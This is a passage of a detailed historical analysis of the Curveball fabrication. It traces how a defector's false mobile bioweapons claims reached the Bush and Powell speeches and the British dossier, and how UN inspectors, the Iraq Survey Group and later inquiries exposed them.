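The Commission concluded that CIA officers criticised Curveball less sharply on paper than in conversation, and that the criticism also weakened on its way up to the agency's leaders. The German officer had reportedly called Curveball "crazy" and a "fabricator". Henoch wrote of "some doubts" and of Curveball "embellishing, a bit". The assistant wrote that a foreign service "may now be downgrading" its view, and by 3 February was writing about "unwelcome surprises".

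The strongest words in this comparison come from conversations that people described after they knew Curveball had lied, so some of those people may have remembered themselves, or the German, as blunter than they were. But the difference between Henoch's email and the assistant's memorandum does not depend on anyone's memory. Berlin's message of 27 January is a partial exception to the pattern, since it was more direct than either document.

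Officers had understandable reasons to be milder in writing. They could not prove that Curveball was lying, and the BND had supposedly promised to contradict them if they repeated what its representative had said. The phrase "cannot vouch" was accurate and easy to defend, but it also applied to many truthful sources, so McLaughlin could not tell from it that Curveball was unusually suspect.

Senior operations officers also said they did not know how much depended on Curveball. Drumheller said he thought the German's warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the analysts had other sources and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". He told the Commission he learned otherwise only when he spoke to McLaughlin, about a week before the speech. Pavitt did not recall knowing in December how central Curveball was, and Kappes said he found out after the war.

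McLaughlin's assistant knew both how heavily the agencies relied on Curveball and how strongly Henoch doubted him. This was enough for him to see the danger, but he treated the dispute as a question for the analyst who knew the reports best.

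## What Bush, Powell and Blair told the public

On 27 January 2003 the CIA's Berlin station wrote that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's story. The next day President Bush used it in his State of the Union address. He told Congress that "we know" from three Iraqi defectors that Iraq had several mobile biological weapons laboratories in the late 1990s. He added that Saddam Hussein had neither disclosed them nor given any evidence of destroying them (White House, 2003).

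Bush did not name the defectors. They were probably the three men the CIA had relied on in July 2002 when it wrote "according to defectors": Curveball; the asylum seeker who later took back his story; and Mohammad Harith, whom the DIA had declared a fabricator eight months before the address. Bush did say that his sources were defectors, and he spoke of the late 1990s, not the present. But his listeners would have assumed that the three were comparable witnesses, when Curveball had supplied nearly all the detail. Bush also faulted Iraq for failing to show that it had destroyed the laboratories, which it could not do if it had never built them.

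According to Prados, Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European division chief, saw a draft of Bush's address. He asked colleagues what WINPAC's analysts had on the mobile plants apart from Curveball, and they told him there was nothing. Prados also writes that Drumheller told the WMD Commission he had tried to delete the passage from the address. The *Case Study* describes his deletions only in connection with Powell's speech, so his attempt to change Bush's is less certain.

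### Powell's speech, claim by claim

Eight days after Bush's address, Colin Powell gave the Security Council a much more detailed account. He said the United States knew about the mobile plants "from eye witness accounts". His main witness, whom he did not name, was Curveball. The table lists the main claims in the transcript of the speech, Powell (2003).

| What Powell told the Council | Who supplied it | What the source had reported | What officials already knew against it |
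|---|---|---|---|
| An Iraqi chemical engineer "supervised one of these facilities" | Curveball | He had led a team that fitted out trucks | No US agency had checked where he had worked |
| The engineer was "present during biological agent production runs" | Curveball | By the BND's account, he had tested equipment and never seen anyone make an agent | BND officers say they had told the Americans this |
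| He was "at the site" of an accident that killed 12 technicians in 1998 | Curveball | The CIA understood that he had been there; the BND says he had heard a rumour | A blood test in 2000 had been inconclusive |
| Three other sources supported him | The asylum seeker, a man who reported in summer 2002, and Harith | Facilities on trailers; production units on trailers and rail cars; research laboratories | The DIA had declared Harith a fabricator, and imagery analysts had not found the asylum seeker's trailers |
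| Iraq had at least seven mobile factories, using perhaps 18 trucks | Curveball, with a calculation added | Seven plants at six sites, only one of which he had visited | Satellite images showed a wall across the trucks' path at that site |
| Drawings showed what the fermenters, tanks and pumps looked like | Artists working for the CIA | Curveball had given descriptions and crude sketches | The CIA had no photograph of such a truck |

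Powell had some basis for the claim about production. Defense HUMINT had reported that one unit had been making agents since 1997. But if the Germans are right, Curveball had tested equipment on one truck, and US officials wrongly described him as the supervisor of a working germ factory. David Kay, who read the file after the invasion, told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball was "not in charge of trucks or production".

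Powell also said that production always began at midnight on Thursdays because Iraq thought inspectors would stay away on Friday, the Muslim holy day. He said the crew had to finish by Friday evening because they could not dismantle the equipment during a run. Details like these make a witness sound as if he had been there. According to the German account, Curveball could only have heard this from someone else or made it up. Checking the inspectors' records to see whether they did stay away on Fridays would have partly tested the story.

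Powell appears to have reached his figure of 18 trucks by multiplication. According to Annex C of the Iraq Survey Group (2004) report, Curveball had described seven production units, one of them on a railway wagon, which leaves six on trucks. Powell said each of these had at least two or three trucks, which gives 12 to 18. He used the higher number and added that there might be more. Nobody had seen 18 trucks, and Curveball claimed to have worked on only one of the six units.

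Powell used "confirmation" loosely. He said that UN inspectors had only vague hints of a mobile programme in the 1990s and that "confirmation came later, in the year 2000", meaning Curveball's story. He then said that a second source and a fourth had "confirmed" such facilities. But Powell acknowledged that the fourth, Harith, had described research laboratories "in addition to" the production plants, so Harith's account would not have confirmed the plants even if it had been true.

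The drawings could not confirm the sources' accounts either. Powell told the Council they showed that "we know what the fermenters look like", but he also said that the artists had worked from the sources' descriptions. A congressional staff member who worked on intelligence told the Los Angeles Times that a drawing was "hearsay", not evidence, and that she realised the case was weak when she saw drawings of trucks instead of photographs.

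Others soon strengthened Powell's claim. He had said that the United States had first-hand descriptions of mobile factories and, a little later, that it knew of at least seven. The United Nations press office combined the two statements in its summary of the meeting, reporting "first-hand descriptions of at least seven" factories. Bush did much the same in a radio address and a statement that month, saying that "first-hand witnesses have informed us" of at least seven. Curveball had claimed to have seen no more than one himself.

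Bush had no apparent reason to doubt Powell's account. On 6 February, in *Remarks on the Iraqi Regime's Noncompliance With United Nations Resolutions* (Bush, 2003), he thanked Powell for a "careful and powerful presentation of the facts".

### Why Powell's review did not catch it

Powell had been careful. On 29 January he and his staff began checking the draft of his speech, item by item, in a conference room next to George Tenet's office at CIA headquarters. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, led a team from the State Department. Tenet or his deputy, John McLaughlin, brought in specialists to present the evidence in their fields, and Powell's team challenged it. Two White House officials, Lewis Libby and Stephen Hadley, were reportedly intent on including particular charges, while Powell was trying to take weak ones out.

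The mobile plants got more scrutiny than most subjects. Powell told the Los Angeles Times that "this is one we really pressed on" and that "the CIA stood by it adamantly". He said Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him the intelligence was "solid".

The people answering Powell's questions believed the story, so pressing them harder was not much use. He could find a weak argument or an exaggeration in what they showed him, but he could not discover a German officer's private warning if nobody mentioned it. Prados writes that CIA officers elsewhere were in an uproar over Curveball during the review, and that the State Department team did not know. According to Wilkerson, the CIA had also told Powell that the accident had injured Curveball, so Powell was testing a stronger story than the one the Germans say they supplied.

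At least one participant in the review, McLaughlin's executive assistant, had heard both sides. He had chaired the meeting on 19 December at which Margaret Henoch argued against relying on Curveball. He had accepted the WINPAC analyst's answer at the time, so he may have thought the matter was settled. But Powell needed to know about the dispute because he was trying to decide how far to trust the material.

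It is not clear whether Powell or his staff asked which American had questioned Curveball, or how many of the reports came from him. Those factual questions would have been harder to answer with reassurance than "Is this solid?", which is a request for an opinion, and truthful answers would have revealed much of the problem.

The review missed Harith for another reason. A Defense HUMINT division chief who attended the coordination meetings on 2 and 3 February knew that his service had issued a fabrication notice about Harith, but he told the WMD Commission he had not realised that the information under discussion came from the same man. Powell was angry when he found out, and said that "people who were even present at my briefings knew it."

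Both accounts can be true. The Commission blamed Defense HUMINT for not reviewing in advance the information Powell was considering. If the official had looked up who supplied the claim, he could have connected that source to the notice, which he already knew about. Powell's staff could not have made that connection because they had never seen the notice.

Valerie Plame Wilson, then an officer in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division, later wrote that her colleagues watched Powell's February 2003 speech with dismay because it was "widely known" that Curveball was not credible. She published this in 2007, when it was public knowledge that he had lied, and WINPAC's analysts did not share that view at the time of the speech.

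### Germany's position

Germany held the presidency of the Security Council in February 2003, and CNN's *Colin Powell Addresses Security Council* (2003) shows its foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, opening the session. Fischer presided while Powell described Curveball, whom Germany was hiding, as a defector hiding "in another country".

The German government opposed the war and did not join the Americans in using Curveball's story to argue for it. But in December the BND had agreed that the United States could publish the information, provided nobody attributed it to Germany. In the email she drafted for McLaughlin's assistant, Henoch wrote that the BND would not refute the information if the Americans kept to this condition, and did not expect Curveball to refute it either. She also warned that the family he had left in Iraq would be killed if he were exposed.

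There was a good reason for secrecy, but it meant that the service best placed to correct Powell had promised not to contradict him. The BND could still complain in private, and its president, August Hanning, reportedly did so after the speech. It is unclear how much Fischer knew about the source when he chaired the meeting. Ministers could have corrected Powell only if they had been told, and they would then have had to weigh the safety of a man's family against publicly challenging an ally over a claim that their own service could neither confirm nor disprove.

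The BND officer who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times, "We were shocked", because the BND had always said the story was unproven. But he assumed the Americans had other evidence, so he may have recognised that Powell was misstating Curveball's account and still believed that the trucks existed.

### Britain's dossier and the inquiries

Tony Blair's government published a version of the claim in a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, four months before Bush's address. The dossier said that UN inspectors had established that Iraq "considered" mobile production, that evidence from defectors over the past two years had "indicated" that such facilities existed, and that "recent intelligence confirms" that the Iraqi military had developed them. The passage appears in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of *Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2016),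 a volume from John Chilcot's public inquiry into the war.

The three verbs progress from an idea to a fact. The first claim had some support in Iraq's own documents. The second depended heavily on Curveball, whom the government did not distinguish from other "defectors". Five months earlier, MI6 had told the CIA that it doubted his reliability but was inclined to believe much of what he said. The government published the claim without mentioning those doubts.

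The source of the "recent intelligence" is less clear. It may have been the man Powell later cited as his third source, since he reported in the summer of 2002. If so, both governments used the same second-hand informant to confirm Curveball's account.

In the dossier's summary, the British government wrote that Iraq had "developed mobile laboratories for military use corroborating earlier reports" about mobile production, as *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* also records. The wording is confused, because nobody had found the laboratories, and only a new, independent report about them could have corroborated the earlier ones. Blair wrote in his foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

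John Scarlett chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's agreed assessments. After the dossier came out, he wrote that Iraq's past possession of weapons might produce rumours there "that might be fed back to us as fact", in a passage printed in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. He thought some defectors' material might be suspect for this reason. Such rumours could plausibly explain Curveball's story, given where he had worked. Scarlett nevertheless wrote that the government's judgment drew on "a range of well-sourced intelligence".

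Robin Butler's official review of the prewar intelligence, published in July 2004, found the German reports seriously flawed. It concluded that they no longer supported the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments that Iraq had recently made biological agent. MI6 blamed the BND for not telling it that Curveball had described only a liquid slurry.

That omission explains why the British overestimated how dangerous the trucks would be, but not why they believed the trucks existed. If the BND had passed on everything Curveball said, MI6 would have had a more accurate record of his story, but the story would still have been false.

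Chilcot's inquiry examined the case again in 2016. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, MI6 withdrew three important streams of its reporting on Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Given Butler's criticism, the reports on mobile plants were probably among them. Chilcot concluded that the government had presented its judgments about the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that was not justified. This criticism applies to Blair as well as to the intelligence services, because it concerns how he used the intelligence, and more careful reporting would not have stopped a careless foreword from misleading the public.

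### What the UN inspectors found

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. In his speech, Powell asked the Council how long it would take them to find "even one of these 18 trucks" among the thousands on Iraq's roads. Trucks would indeed have been hard to find, so a failed search would be weak evidence against his claim. But Curveball had also described buildings, which were easier to check because they could not be moved.

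On 8 February an American-led UN biological team spent three and a half hours at Djerf al-Naddaf, the warehouse site where Curveball said he had helped assemble a truck. A British inspector on the team had helped bring the intelligence file from New York, so he could compare the building with Curveball's description. He found no garage doors where the trucks were supposed to drive in, and a solid wall around most of the building.

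The missing doors were much better evidence than the team's negative tests for germs. The microbiologist took only five small samples, more than four years after the supposed accident, so the tests could not rule it out.

The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed the British inspector's observations. It found that the ends of the building were continuous sheet metal, with no sign that anyone had removed a door. It also found that workers had altered the interior in 1999, so it could not exclude other changes that were harder to detect. Even so, Curveball's account could be true only if Iraq had hidden every trace of the doors and the trucks had somehow got past the walls.

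Inspectors went to other places on Curveball's list. On 10 February, one team visited a seed-processing plant about 20 kilometres east of Numaniyah and another went to a railway siding near Mosul, according to daily inspection notes from the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2003). Curveball had placed a truck-mounted plant in the Numaniyah area and the rail-mounted one at Mosul. The Iraq Survey Group later examined a seed plant near Numaniyah, possibly the same one, and found its warehouse doorways too low for the trailers he had described.

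A biological team inspected Djerf al-Naddaf again on 28 February (IAEA, 2003). On 3 March, another team visited the state seed company that ran the site (United Nations, 2003). Inspectors also questioned managers, seized documents and used ground-penetrating radar at the suspect sites.

Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, did not dismiss the claim after the first visits. On 14 February he still referred to "persistent intelligence reports" of mobile plants and wanted to use surveillance aircraft to watch for trucks, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). On 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), he told the Council that inspectors had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but had so far found no evidence of banned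 activity.

The inspectors had checked the part of Curveball's story that was easiest to check, and it was wrong about the one site he claimed to know personally. This removed much of the reason to believe in the mobile plants he described. It did not prove that Iraq had no mobile plants, and Blix did not claim that it did.

The inspectors' visits do not appear to have changed any US assessment before the war. WINPAC's analysts had already explained away the wall in the satellite images. What the inspectors saw on the ground should have made that explanation harder to defend, but the agencies did not withdraw the claim or add a warning. In a February 2003 paper, the CIA credited Iraq with "a wide range" of biological agents and delivery systems, and named 21 agents that Iraq might use.

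The Iraqi government seems to have taken Powell's claim seriously. A former CIA official who helped question Iraqi officials after the war said they had "scoured the country for trailers" after the speech, terrified that the story was true and that they could not explain it.

On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion began, Blix also told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. He said the remaining disarmament work would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months," even with Iraq's active help.

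## The captured trailers and the slow retraction

On 19 April 2003, ten days after Baghdad fell, Kurdish fighters near Tall Kayf in northern Iraq confiscated a trailer that a looter had stolen from a truck park in Mosul. It carried a steel tank, compressors, gas cylinders and a large chiller. According to the Iraq Survey Group, US soldiers found a second trailer on 11 May, half-built and without tyres, outside the al-Kindi military research centre in Mosul. Of everything found in Iraq, these two trailers looked the most like the mobile plants Curveball had described.

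Stephen Cambone, the Pentagon's head of intelligence, announced the capture of the first trailer on 7 May. *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* (Rhem, 2003), a Defense Department report, said he told reporters that American and British experts had concluded that the trailer did not appear to do anything "beyond production of biological weapons". The Washington Times (2003) instead quoted him as saying that it had no apparent function "beyond what the defector said it was for". If that was his wording, the experts were already using Curveball's account to interpret the trailer.

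Tests found no trace of a biological agent. Cambone said someone seemed to have washed the equipment with a caustic substance, and US analysts suspected the Iraqis had cleaned up the evidence. But caustic soda is also an ingredient for making hydrogen, which the Iraqis said was the trailers' purpose.

### Germs or hydrogen

Officials at al-Kindi told the Americans that the trailers produced hydrogen to fill balloons. Artillery crews use these balloons to gather the weather data they need to calculate where their shells will land, as the Las Vegas Sun explained.

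The Iraq Survey Group described how the trailers made hydrogen. The crew spread 10 to 12 kilograms of aluminium powder over the floor of the tank, covered it with a little caustic soda, sealed the tank and added water a few litres at a time. The aluminium reacted with the water to produce hydrogen, aluminium hydroxide and a lot of heat. A compressor pushed the hydrogen into five cylinders, which held enough for about three balloons.

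Growing bacteria takes longer and needs much more control. Operators have to keep one kind of microbe alive for a day or two at a steady temperature, usually with plenty of air, and keep all other microbes out.

Two groups examined whether the trailers could do this. Nine technical experts on a Pentagon-sponsored mission inspected them in Baghdad on 25 and 26 May and reported their findings in the Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003). The Iraq Survey Group later studied them separately. The table combines both groups' main findings, most of which concern the first and more complete trailer.

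| Feature | What growing bacteria requires | What the trailer had | What making hydrogen requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterility | A way to sterilise the tank, and sterile air and water | No sterilising system, and filters that let microbes through | None |
| Mixing | A stirrer, or air bubbling up from the bottom | No stirrer, and an air pipe that ended about halfway down | None |
| Temperature | Mild, steady warmth | A powerful chiller and no heater | Strong cooling, because the reaction is hot |
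| Monitoring | Probes for acidity and oxygen, and a safe way to take samples | Neither | Pressure and temperature gauges, which it had |
| Exhaust gas | An outlet or storage for about 729,000 litres per run | Five cylinders holding about 20,000 litres | Storage for about 10,000 litres per batch |
| Fire safety | No special protection | An explosion-proof compressor box, spark-resistant lights and a lightning rod | Protection against explosion |

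The gas cylinders fitted the theory that the trailers made biological weapons especially badly. CIA analysts thought the trailer captured its exhaust in the cylinders so that nobody could detect what it was making. The Iraq Survey Group assumed a working volume of 450 litres, with three-quarters of that volume of air flowing through each minute. Over 36 hours, that comes to 729,000 litres of air. The five cylinders would have been full within an hour. The Jefferson team calculated that for a 24-hour run, the crew would have to change the cylinders every 45 minutes and would need a second truck to carry the 160 cylinders.

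The Jefferson team warned that making hydrogen in the trailer would carry a serious risk of explosion, because the crew had no way to flush oxygen out of the tank before starting. The team accepted that someone could modify the trailer to ferment something inefficiently, but pointed out that "Fermentation could take place in virtually any empty vessel." The Iraq Survey Group estimated that even a working version would need at least four days to make enough agent for one bomb.

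Documents from al-Kindi cleared up most of the remaining doubt about the trailers' purpose. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had ordered two hydrogen generators on 23 June 2001. According to a report dated 29 December 2002, a test run filled five cylinders, and the crew used the hydrogen to launch a balloon. The artillery officers complained that the trailer was too heavy and not rugged enough for field use. The Iraq Survey Group thought such detailed records would have been extremely difficult to forge. A forger would also have had little reason to make up the officers' complaints.

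An American analyst could honestly mistake the trailers for biological weapons plants, since some of Iraq's own weapons scientists did. The Americans showed the trailers, or photographs of them, to six Iraqis who had worked on the old biological programme or helped to hide it. Rihab Taha, who had headed its bacterial work, was quite sure that the trailer was not a biological laboratory. Amir al-Sa'adi, the former deputy head of military industry, said, "Anyone who told you this is bio should be fired." But one of Taha's former advisers was about 95% sure that it was for biological use, and the man who had put the old programme's agents into weapons was 85% sure. Those whom the Americans asked whether it was for making hydrogen dismissed the idea.

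### Two contrary reports in two days

On 27 May 2003 the Jefferson team sent a preliminary summary of its findings. In its full report in June, the team concluded that the trailers "could not be used as a transportable biological production system" as they stood and seemed designed to make a gas by a chemical reaction.

On 28 May 2003 the CIA published *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants*, a paper it had written with the DIA. The agencies called the trailers "the strongest evidence to date that Iraq was hiding a biological warfare program". The next day President Bush said, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction." His spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said there was now "proof positive", RFE/RL reported.

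The agencies' analysts had an answer for everything that did not fit:

- The samples contained no agent, but the analysts had not expected any, because they suspected that the Iraqis had thoroughly decontaminated the trailer.
- The trailers lacked equipment for preparing the growth medium and processing the agent. The analysts thought this was probably on one or two companion trailers that nobody had found.
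- Curveball had described flatbed trailers with hydraulic legs and 18 pumps. The captured trailer had three pumps, no such legs and a cooling unit missing from the original design. The analysts attributed these differences to "design improvements".
- Hydrogen production was a plausible "cover story", but the trailer would be an inefficient way to make it, and was larger than the usual generators for weather balloons.

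Each of these answers was possible, but together they made it hard for anything on the trailer to count against the theory. The analysts also wrote, wrongly, that Iraq had not declared the trailer to the United Nations, and they treated the supposed omission as suspicious. Al-Kindi had listed a "production station" for hydrogen gas in its December 2002 declaration to the inspectors.

The paper was more candid than the October 2002 estimate in one respect, because the agencies stated that most of their information came from one chemical engineer. But they also wrote that he had "managed" one of the plants, and listed three other sources as corroboration. One of those sources was apparently Mohammad Harith, whom the DIA had declared a fabricator a year earlier.

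The public did not learn of the Jefferson team's findings until April 2006, when the Washington Post reported them. The White House replied the same day in *The Washington Post's Reckless Reporting On WMD Claims* (2006), arguing that Bush had relied on the joint view of the CIA and DIA and that the team had sent only a "preliminary finding". It also quoted an unnamed intelligence official as saying that "you don't change a report that has been coordinated" among the agencies because of a field report.

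This is a reasonable defence of Bush, since nothing in the public record shows that he had seen the summary. The Jefferson team did describe its report as a technical study, not an intelligence assessment, and expected another team to combine it with other information. But the official's rule makes more sense for a paper already in use than for one the CIA had yet to publish. The CIA could have waited a few weeks, or added a sentence saying that nine experts who had just inspected both trailers disagreed. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the paper had seen the summary.

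On 9 August 2003, a front-page New York Times article headed "Iraqi Trailers Said to Make Hydrogen, Not Biological Arms" publicly challenged the official view. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in its 2004 final report that Iraq had "almost certainly designed and built" the trailers exclusively to generate hydrogen.

### How Curveball came to confirm himself

The CIA attributed its confidence, despite the negative samples, to the equipment, the design and "the source's description", which came from Curveball. Broad (2003) reported in the New York Times that, according to an intelligence official, the agencies were convinced mainly by how closely the trailers matched the testimony of Iraqi sources.

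Curveball had also seen photographs of the trailers. According to the CIA, he picked one out from among pictures of unrelated equipment, recognised it as a plant like the one he had managed, and pointed to parts that his own unit had contained. The *Case Study* reports only that he identified components as similar to those he had described.

The CIA was now using the trailer to support Curveball's story and using Curveball to identify the trailer. His choice of photograph was very weak evidence. None of the other pictures showed anything similar, so an honest engineer who had worked on such a plant would probably have picked the trailer, but so would a liar who remembered what he had told the BND. Curveball also had strong reason to agree that the Americans had found his truck. He might have seen it already, since the Pentagon had announced the first trailer on 7 May and nobody has published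 the date he saw the photographs.

The CIA could have made the test harder by including a known hydrogen generator and an ordinary industrial fermenter among the pictures. It could also have asked Curveball beforehand for details that did not appear in his earlier reports. Once the trailers turned out to be hydrogen generators, his claim to recognise them as a germ plant became evidence against him.

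### What investigators learned about him

In early summer 2003 a team of US analysts went to Iraq to investigate the biological programme. At least one WINPAC analyst on the team, and some from the DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau, came to doubt that the trailers had anything to do with weapons. They also began to find problems with Curveball.

The people Curveball had named as working on the mobile plants all denied knowing of any such project, and the supposed designers did not know who he was. In September WINPAC's analysts interviewed several of his supervisors at the engineering centre. The supervisors, along with his friends and relatives, all confirmed that the centre had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret mobile programme began.

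A relative said Curveball had spent long periods abroad between 1995 and 1999. His family also said he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident in 1998, and by January 2004 the CIA had obtained travel records that confirmed this.

Some of these findings were stronger than others. Iraqi engineers under foreign occupation might well have denied working on an illegal weapon even if they had done so. Curveball's dismissal was stronger evidence, because it removed his access to the programme at the very start. The travel records were stronger still, because they did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They mattered less if he had only heard about the accident, as the BND said, but they ruled out the CIA's belief that he had been present.

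The Iraq Survey Group also looked for the programme itself. It identified nearly 90 people who might have been involved or had links to the sites, and questioned more than 60. It reported that none of those questioned supported Curveball's account of a mobile weapons programme. Some were evasive, and the investigators could not tell whether they were hiding mobile plants or something else.

The sites Curveball had named yielded no evidence either. Two had features that ruled out the use he described. A warehouse at Tikrit was big enough for the trailers but had no sign of the false walls that would have concealed them. The rail yard at Mosul could hold the wagon he had described, but long-serving employees said that nobody had ever hidden unusual equipment there. Looters had destroyed a sixth site, at Huwayjah. The investigators acknowledged that this left some gaps, but they found no evidence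 that Iraq had possessed or was developing biological production plants on road vehicles or railway wagons.

The investigators found one detail that may help explain where Curveball got the idea. His former colleagues had designed plants to clean seed and treat it with fungicide, and had considered a mobile version before deciding to install the equipment in buildings. If Curveball heard about the mobile version while he worked there, he could have based his story on it and changed only the purpose of the equipment. The investigators did not suggest this connection, and nobody has shown that he knew of the plan.

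### Seven months from "all false" to a recall

At the end of October 2003 the WINPAC analysts who had investigated Curveball told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that he was a fabricator and that his reporting was "all false". Other WINPAC analysts and managers at CIA headquarters continued to support him. Most analysts changed their minds in January 2004, when the travel records arrived. The analysts' findings reached George Tenet on 4 February, almost a year after Powell's speech, but the *Case Study* found that CIA management was still reluctant to admit that Curveball had lied.

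In March 2004 the BND finally let the CIA question Curveball. The interviewers showed him satellite images of Djerf al-Naddaf, where a wall blocked the path his trucks had supposedly taken, and asked him why the images differed from his description. He could not or would not explain. The CIA concluded that he had made up his reporting, and in May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all of it.

The CIA's Inspector General, the agency's internal investigator, later gave three main reasons for the delay:

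1. Senior managers were determined to let the Iraq Survey Group finish its work before they corrected the analysis of the mobile plants. They did not want to correct it twice if the searchers found something new.
2. The CIA was trying to get access to Curveball, and managers feared disowning him only to find that his story stood up when they questioned him.
3. The managers of WINPAC's biological and chemical group were struggling to reconcile sharp disagreements among their own analysts.

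WINPAC's analysts said that managers had been slow to retreat from Curveball's account because of how it would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders worked, and to "downtown", presumably the White House and the rest of the government.

Both explanations may be right, since a manager worried about embarrassment would naturally find good reasons to wait. The third reason probably describes a real difficulty, at least until January. The second is much less convincing, because the agencies had accepted Curveball's story for three years without questioning him but now wanted to interview him before rejecting it.

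In October 2003, the CIA could have told everyone who had received the reports that its own investigators now thought the source was lying and that it was still trying to question him. That statement would have remained true even if Curveball had vindicated himself in March. Waiting for the interview might have been sensible if the only options had been a full recall or doing nothing. But the Inspector General's reasons don't explain why the recall took until May, when the interview took place in March.

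### The confession

In February 2011 Curveball admitted to the Guardian, in an interview that Common Dreams republished, that he had invented the mobile trucks and secret factories. Arab News' *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence* (2011) quotes him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime." According to DefenceTalk, he said a German official called "Dr Paul" had told him that Iraq had a dictator and that he needed to help. TNT Magazine reported that he later gave the same motive to the BBC programme Modern Spies, saying, "My main purpose was to topple the tyrant in Iraq."

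In 2004 the CIA had suggested a simpler motive, that he wanted permanent asylum. He may have had both motives. Many Iraqi refugees hated Saddam, and Curveball could have welcomed the chance to harm him while improving his own position. He kept answering the BND's questions in 2002, after he had won asylum, which gives his own explanation some support. But by then he depended on the BND for money and protection, and he could have lost both by withdrawing his story.

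Several details of his own story cast doubt on the political motive. He told the Guardian that Powell's speech had shocked him, and accused the BND of breaking an agreement not to pass his information to other countries. If he had hoped to bring down Saddam, he should have wanted the United States to hear his story, because Germany was not going to overthrow Saddam by itself. He also appears to have got the dates wrong. According to the Guardian's account, as Arab News summarised it, the BND approached him in March 2000. But Defense HUMINT had begun distributing his reports that January, so he was already telling the story before any appeal from "Dr Paul" in March.

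His behaviour after the invasion is even harder to reconcile with his 2011 claim that he lied to remove Saddam. Saddam lost power in April 2003, but Curveball later identified the captured trailers as germ plants, and in March 2004 he still did not tell the CIA the truth. Fear of punishment or shame might explain this, but so would a wish to protect the life the BND had given him. He confessed only after he had become a German citizen and the monthly payments had ended.

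Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's former European division chief, called the confession "fascinating" and said it made him feel better, according to the Deccan Herald. He thought a number of people still believed there was something in Curveball's story "even now," almost seven years after the CIA had withdrawn it.

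## What the inquiries blamed and what the agencies changed

Two months after the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report on the prewar intelligence. All nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the committee approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The committee blamed "a series of failures, particularly in analytic trade craft", the methods analysts use to test and present evidence. It also found that "group think" led analysts, collectors and managers to read ambiguous evidence as proof of Iraqi weapons and to play down evidence to the contrary.

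In March 2005, the WMD Commission's *Case Study* called the agencies' work "a major intelligence failure", and not only because they had been wrong. The Commission thought they could have been "less wrong" and should have been more candid about how little they knew. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, or for missing decisions that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about.

The Commission also criticised how the agencies rewarded their staff. The CIA and DIA judged case officers largely by how many sources they recruited, and the CIA judged analysts by how many papers they finished. Neither group had much incentive to spend months finding out whether an existing source was lying.

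### The dispute over political pressure

The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts denied that it had when questioned in detail. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who investigates complaints that officers have shaped intelligence to please policymakers, reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. He thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but by pressure he meant the volume of work and the seniority of the people demanding it.

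The dates support the inquiries. The agencies had accepted Curveball's story and raised their estimate of the biological threat before George W. Bush took office, so a wish to please his White House cannot explain those decisions. It also cannot explain why the BND kept officially backing Curveball while the German government opposed the war.

The analysts' denials are weaker evidence, because someone who changed a judgment to please a superior has good reason not to admit it, and someone who was influenced without noticing cannot report it. The Commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so it examined only the intelligence agencies' side.

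Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, became the best-known critic of the inquiries' view. In his account, nobody had to order a conclusion, because everyone knew which policy the government preferred and that knowledge affected which doubts people pursued. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who briefed the vice president, calls this "indirect politicization" in *What They Want to Hear* (2026), an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. She thinks it is probably the hardest kind of politicization to prove, because people who give way can tell themselves that they were persuaded.

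Some of the Commission's own evidence supports Pillar. The person in his post, evidently Pillar himself, told the Commission that analysts had worked amid a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraq's weapons, but that he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

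WINPAC's analysts described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of them said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate. This suggests a general habit of conformity more than pressure specific to Iraq.

The clearest punishment for dissent came after the invasion. An analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator said his office director "read the riot act" to him, accused him of "making waves" and later asked him to leave WINPAC. A colleague who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons said managers told him to leave too. By March 2005, ten months after the recall, WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of the biological programme. Either political pressure or embarrassment could explain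 this.

Pillar's argument is strongest for the weeks before Powell's speech. When the doctor raised doubts, his supervisor dismissed them because war was coming anyway, and John McLaughlin's assistant worried about "unwelcome surprises". Ordinary mistakes had put Curveball at the centre of the agencies' case. The approaching war helps to explain why so few people wanted to reopen that case, though McLaughlin's assistant may simply have trusted WINPAC's analyst.

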